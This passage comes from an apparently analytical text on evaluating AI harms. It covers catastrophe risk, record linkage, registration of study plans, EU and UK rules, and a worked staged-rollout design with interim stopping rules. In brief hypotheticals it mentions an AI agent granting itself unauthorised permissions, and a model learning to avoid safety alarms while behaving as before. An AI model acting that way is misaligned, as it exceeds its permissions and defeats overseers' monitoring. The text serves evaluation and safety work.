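Designs that measure outcomes can't measure a harm until it has happened. In the study of 2.35 million people per group, researchers would expect about 47 psychotic episodes among people with the chatbot, around half of them due to it. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, it would have to be involved in about 96 deaths before researchers could estimate that rate to within 20%. Society can learn from harms like these because each one is limited, and the developer can fix or withdraw the product before it harms many more people. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that killed millions, withdrawing it afterwards would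 be too late. Researchers might also have no comparison group, since a pandemic would reach countries that never had the model.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If the chance of a catastrophe had been the same in each of those years, four years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only chances above about 53% a year. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and the chance is unlikely to stay the same as models become more capable.

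These designs also work on warning signs and safety measures, which are far more common than catastrophes. California acted on warning signs when it barred Waymo from freeways. According to Sataua, three cars had driven into a construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, but Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Measuring warning signs also takes much smaller samples. Suppose an AI agent tries to give itself permissions it shouldn't have in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and a new safeguard halves that rate. By the formula above, detecting the drop would take about 47,000 tasks per group, which a large developer could collect quickly.

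This is a good reason to use the designs, but the warning sign is another early indicator and has to meet the same condition. Fatal car crashes are common enough that researchers can check whether close calls predict them. There are no AI catastrophes to check against, so evidence linking an agent's small violations to a disaster has to come from theory or laboratory tests. A safeguard might also remove the warning sign without removing the danger. For example, a model trained to set off fewer alarms may learn to avoid the alarms and otherwise behave as before.

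An average effect can also mislead when the danger comes from a few determined people. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of requests for help with a weapon. Most people who are refused will give up, so a study would find a large fall in misuse. But someone who makes 100 different attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 99.4% chance of getting through at least once.

The defender's reply is therefore stronger for bad results than for good ones. If a filter fails to reduce common, careless misuse, it is unlikely to stop an expert, and the developer should act on that finding. But reducing careless misuse doesn't show that the filter would stop an expert. For catastrophic risks, the main safeguards have to work before any harm occurs. For example, a developer can test for dangerous capabilities in a laboratory and withhold a model that has them until there is a reliable way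 to prevent their misuse.

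## Planning a release so that its effects can be measured

Most of the studies described so far relied on whatever comparison a launch, ban or outage happened to create. A developer that plans ahead can do much better, but it needs outcome data from other organizations. Its own records cover when each person got access, how much they used the product, which version they had and how its classifiers scored their messages. Hospitals hold admission records, schools hold exam results, employers hold pay and absence records, and police hold crime records. If someone talked to a chatbot about suicide every night in March and then stopped, the company's logs won't show whether that person recovered, moved to a rival chatbot or died.

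### Linking the records

To join the two sets of records, analysts have to identify the same person in both. A hospital has a name, a date of birth and a patient number, while a chatbot company may have only an email address and a false date of birth. Analysts match people on whatever details the records share, so they miss some true matches and link some records that belong to different people.

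Missed links can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people go into hospital in a given year, with or without a new chatbot feature. Analysts link 80% of the people with the feature to their hospital records but only 60% of the others, because active users keep their details up to date. They will count 8 admissions per 1,000 in the first group and 6 in the second, so the feature will appear to raise admissions by a third.

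Public bodies often ask a trusted third party to link records. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's manual on evaluation, describes how this worked for a programme that supported troubled families. Local authorities sent names and birth dates to the Office for National Statistics, which gave each person a new number. Other departments used the details to find police, school or benefit records, and returned them with the number but without the name. The agreements took two years to negotiate, and a chatbot company that waited that long to link records would have replaced its model several times.

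Privacy-preserving linkage limits what each party sees. In the simplest version, both organisations use the same secret key to turn each name and birth date into a code, then compare codes. One typing error produces a completely different code, so some systems encode fragments of each name to detect near matches, although this reveals more. Secure computation lets a hospital and a developer calculate the number of admissions in each group without showing each other any records.

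These methods can't supply details that the developer never collected, and using them still requires a legal basis. Even perfect linkage doesn't remove confounders. The results can also identify people, for example if a table shows one psychiatric admission among the users in a village. Adding random noise to the counts prevents this, but noise of three or four cases would hide a rare harm.

Releasing by region avoids most of these problems. If whole regions get access on known dates, a health service can supply monthly admissions for each region, so researchers don't need personal records. However, residents who never use the product dilute the measured effect.

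### When the developer runs the study

A developer has a financial interest in the result and usually chooses what to measure. Wilder and Zhou point out that researchers often pick an outcome because the platform already records it, and ask them to explain how that outcome relates to people's welfare. Time spent with a chatbot, for example, could rise because users have become lonelier.

The developer can also choose a flattering comparison, such as the previous version of its own chatbot, and decide whether to publish. Suppose a feature does nothing and the developer tests its effect on ten unrelated outcomes. There is a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement by luck, and the developer could publish only that result. Hiding a harm is even easier, because a study with too few people will usually show no significant effect.

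Registration makes both tricks harder. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan that names the outcome, the comparison, the sample size and the analysis. Wilder and Zhou want machine learning conferences to make authors declare whether they registered a plan. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) reports that the Magenta Book now recommends registering plans and sharing code. HM Treasury also wants evaluators to publish their power calculations, which would show when a study is too small to detect a harm.

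Registration can't force a company to publish, but it lets everyone see that a result is missing. It is less useful for studies of past events, because the analysts may already have looked at the data. For those studies, the best option is to register the plan before hospitals or schools hand over the outcome data.

Outside analysts help if their contract guarantees the right to publish and they receive the outcome data directly. Their independence adds little credibility if the company supplies all the data and can veto the paper.

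A neutral body could also choose which customers get access first, so that a developer can't pick those most likely to make the product look good. But that isn't enough. The Trump administration approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody created a comparable group of customers who had to wait. The body would need instructions to make each wave of customers similar to the others, and some legal power, since a company could otherwise ignore it and launch everywhere.

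### What European law requires

Two European laws oblige developers to collect or share some of this data, but neither makes them leave a comparison group.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk uses include hiring, marking exams and some medical devices, so most general chatbots fall outside both articles.

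The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of August 2026 did not change, and the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists the duties in both articles as already in force for AI in regulated products. However, the rules that define which of these products are high-risk, and the standards that monitoring is supposed to check, don't apply to them until 2028, so a provider could plausibly argue that it has nothing to monitor yet.

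Even when all the requirements apply, a provider won't have to estimate what would have happened without its system. It must keep its monitoring plan in the technical documentation that regulators can inspect, but it doesn't have to publish the results or give them to researchers. The Commission has to issue guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask for the date each group got access and a description of any comparison group.

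The Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over most products that a developer builds on its own model. The Office can order the developer to explain its systems and preserve its data, and can fine it for refusing. An order to keep logs could save data that a later study needs, but the Office may use what it collects only to enforce the AI Act.

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers more access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure. If the regulator approves them, the company must give them data for research on systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to mental health.

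This recently became relevant to chatbots when the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine. It is the first generative AI service in that category, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* notes safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets, so researchers won't get everything they ask for.

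*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the DSA's duties attach to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. A study of whether late-night conversations make people lonelier might therefore fall outside their scope. Article 40 also covers only data that the company already has. A researcher could request access dates, version histories and classifier scores, but couldn't make OpenAI survey its users, delay a launch in some regions or obtain hospital records.

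### The British order of preference

The British government gives its departments more direct advice on design in Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024). The guidance advises them to look first for a way to run a randomised trial, then consider a quasi-experiment, and use theory-based methods where those don't fit or can't explain the result.

A randomised trial is the first option to consider because randomisation makes the groups comparable and is unusually easy with AI tools. A department controls who can log in and when, so it can randomise access, the date of access, or encouragement to use the tool. It can often randomise individuals, which requires a smaller sample than randomising whole offices.

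Quasi-experiments come second because they need enough good data to build a comparison group and adjust for differences between the groups. They are most useful when a department has already released a tool, but a department can also plan a quasi-experiment before release by setting a cutoff or staggering the launch. Theory-based methods combine several kinds of evidence about how a tool might have caused a change. They suit cases where many things change together or the outcomes are hard to predict, but they don't give a precise estimate of the effect.

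One of the guidance's hypothetical cases illustrates the problem with planning late. About 300 of England's 6,000 or so general practices volunteer to try an AI that warns doctors when a patient's chronic lung disease is about to flare up. A year later every practice gets it. The evaluators have to match the volunteer practices' patients with similar patients elsewhere and compare changes, which can't rule out that keen practices were already improving. A trial would have been feasible if someone had planned it before the pilot.

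The evidence is weaker in another case, where a government website replaces its old chatbot with an AI one two months after a general overhaul. User satisfaction rises faster after the AI chatbot arrives than after the overhaul. The evaluators treat this as evidence that the chatbot helped, but the overhaul's benefits may have taken two months to appear. Users log in before chatting, so the department could have tested this by keeping a random half of them on the old chatbot for a few weeks and comparing the two groups' satisfaction.

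The order of preference is sound, and private developers could follow it too, although the guidance doesn't bind them. The government updated the web version of the guidance in July 2025, and HM Treasury still refers evaluators to it.

### Who waits and who goes first

Randomising the order of a release means making some people wait. How much that matters depends on how strong the existing evidence of benefit is. Waiting for a companion feature isn't clearly a loss if nobody knows whether it helps or harms. But if earlier trials have shown that a hospital alert saves lives, delaying it for a year will lead to avoidable deaths, and researchers should shorten the wait or find another comparison.

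The people who go first take the opposite risk. A company that chooses the order itself might start where regulators are weakest or customers are least likely to sue. Choosing by lottery spreads the risk more fairly, but it doesn't make a dangerous product acceptable.

Consent is harder to get from everyone a release affects. Under HM Treasury's principles, participants should know the purpose of the research and how evaluators will use their data, and should be free to withdraw. Users can agree to a survey or turn a feature off. But a chatbot also affects people who never open it, such as a user's friend who gets fewer phone calls or a child whose father uses it during dinner. They can refuse to answer questions, but they can't opt out of the effects of other people's use.

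A developer can't ask everyone in a region for permission, but it can submit the plan to an ethics committee, announce it publicly, consult people who might be affected and give them a way to complain to someone outside the company. A mayor or regulator can allow the study but can't consent on residents' behalf. Even together, these steps are weaker than consent, so they are enough only when the likely harm is modest and reversible.

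An ordinary launch affects the same bystanders as a randomised release, but without any ethics review. Blocking the randomised release would protect nobody if the company launched everywhere instead. Still, researchers take on duties that an ordinary launch doesn't involve, because they collect personal data and deliberately withhold the system from people who might benefit.

Commercial pressure is probably a bigger obstacle to staged release than ethics. Customers who read about a feature they can't have may switch to a rival, and a slow release gives competitors time to copy it. OpenAI left only days between the waves of GPT-6 Astra's release. A company that waits while others don't bears the whole commercial loss, though everyone benefits from the evidence it produces. This is the best argument for legally requiring staged release for some products.

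### A plan for 40 regions

Suppose a company has built a feature that makes its chatbot message users first every evening, in a country with 40 regions of similar size. The messages might comfort people, or might replace calls to friends. The company runs a small pilot to fix faults but doesn't use it to judge the effect, as Wilder and Zhou advise for pilots. It then registers a plan, and a neutral board draws lots for the order:

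| Group | Regions | Feature starts |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 8 | Month 3 |
| Wave 2 | 8 | Month 5 |
| Wave 3 | 8 | Month 7 |
| Wave 4 | 8 | Month 9 |
| Held back | 8 | After month 12, if the results allow |

This is a stepped-wedge design with one group held back to the end. In month 12 the first wave has had the feature for ten months and the last group has never had it, so the board can compare the two to look for slow effects.

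The company gives up 176 of the 400 region-months it would have had by launching everywhere in month 3, or 44% of the feature's first ten months. Releasing to 32 regions at once and holding back eight would give up only 20%, but four-fifths of users would have the feature before anyone had checked it.

**Version.** The company keeps the feature's instructions and filters fixed for the year. Freezing the underlying model for that long is unrealistic, so the company releases each model update to all 40 regions on the same day and logs it. The study then measures the feature's effect averaged over the models used that year.

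**Outcomes.** The main outcome is loneliness on the 0 to 100 scale. A survey firm that reports to the board questions the same 500 account holders in each region every month, starting in month 1. It chooses them from accounts that existed before the company announced the feature, so lonely newcomers can't change the average. It keeps surveying people who stop using the chatbot, and it also asks everyone in the sample how often they see friends. Hospitals supply monthly counts of self-harm admissions for each region.

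Outside analysts publish the results, whatever they show, within three months of the study's end. Until then, only the analysts and the board see the results, so the company can't adjust its marketing in response.

### Why repeated checks need stricter thresholds

The board checks the loneliness results at the end of months 4, 6, 8 and 12. If the feature does nothing, a single check at the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. With four evenly spaced checks of accumulating data, the chance of at least one significant result rises to about 13%, and with ten checks to about 19%. A company that stopped as soon as the results looked good could use this to announce a benefit that doesn't exist, and a board quick to react to bad results would halt too many harmless features.

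The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With four checks, each gets 1.25%, and the threshold rises to 2.5 standard errors. This is slightly stricter than necessary, because successive checks share some of the same data. One alternative uses 2.36 standard errors at every check. Another starts at about 4 standard errors and falls to about 2 at the last check. It suits a claim of benefit but would rarely stop a harmful feature early. If a pause would cause little disruption and the possible harm is serious, the board can reasonably accept more false alarms, provided it sets the threshold before seeing any data.

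At each check, analysts calculate how much every region's average has changed since the first two months, then compare regions with and without the feature. Suppose these changes would have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across regions without the feature. At the first check the standard error is

1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/32) = 0.59 points

and at the second and third it is 0.48. Adding and subtracting 2.5 standard errors gives a range for the effect, and the registered plan says what the board will do with it:

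- If the whole range is above zero, the rollout halts.
- If the range includes zero or lies below it, and stays below two points, the next wave starts. Two points is the largest rise in average loneliness that the board will accept.
- Otherwise no new wave starts before the next check.

The second rule is there because finding no significant harm proves little this early. If the feature raised average loneliness by one point, the first check would halt the rollout only about one time in five. But requiring evidence against a large harm would also hold back a harmless feature at the first check about one time in five.

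A separate rule covers events too rare for these statistics to detect. If reviewers find that the feature probably contributed to a death or serious injury, the board pauses the release at once, without waiting for a significant rise in hospital admissions.

These invented results would stop the rollout in month 8:

| Check | Regions with the feature | Estimated rise in loneliness | Range | Decision |
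|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 8 | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 | Start wave 2 |
| Month 6 | 16 | 0.7 | −0.5 to 1.9 | Start wave 3 |
| Month 8 | 24 | 1.4 | 0.2 to 2.6 | Halt |

If 30% of account holders use the feature and it affects nobody else, a rise of 1.4 points means it makes its users about 4.7 points lonelier. The company doesn't release it in the remaining 16 regions. In the 24 that have it, the company stops offering it to new users and gives existing users several weeks' warning before withdrawing it, because some of them may have come to depend on the evening messages. The company continues the survey during the withdrawal to see whether their loneliness falls again.
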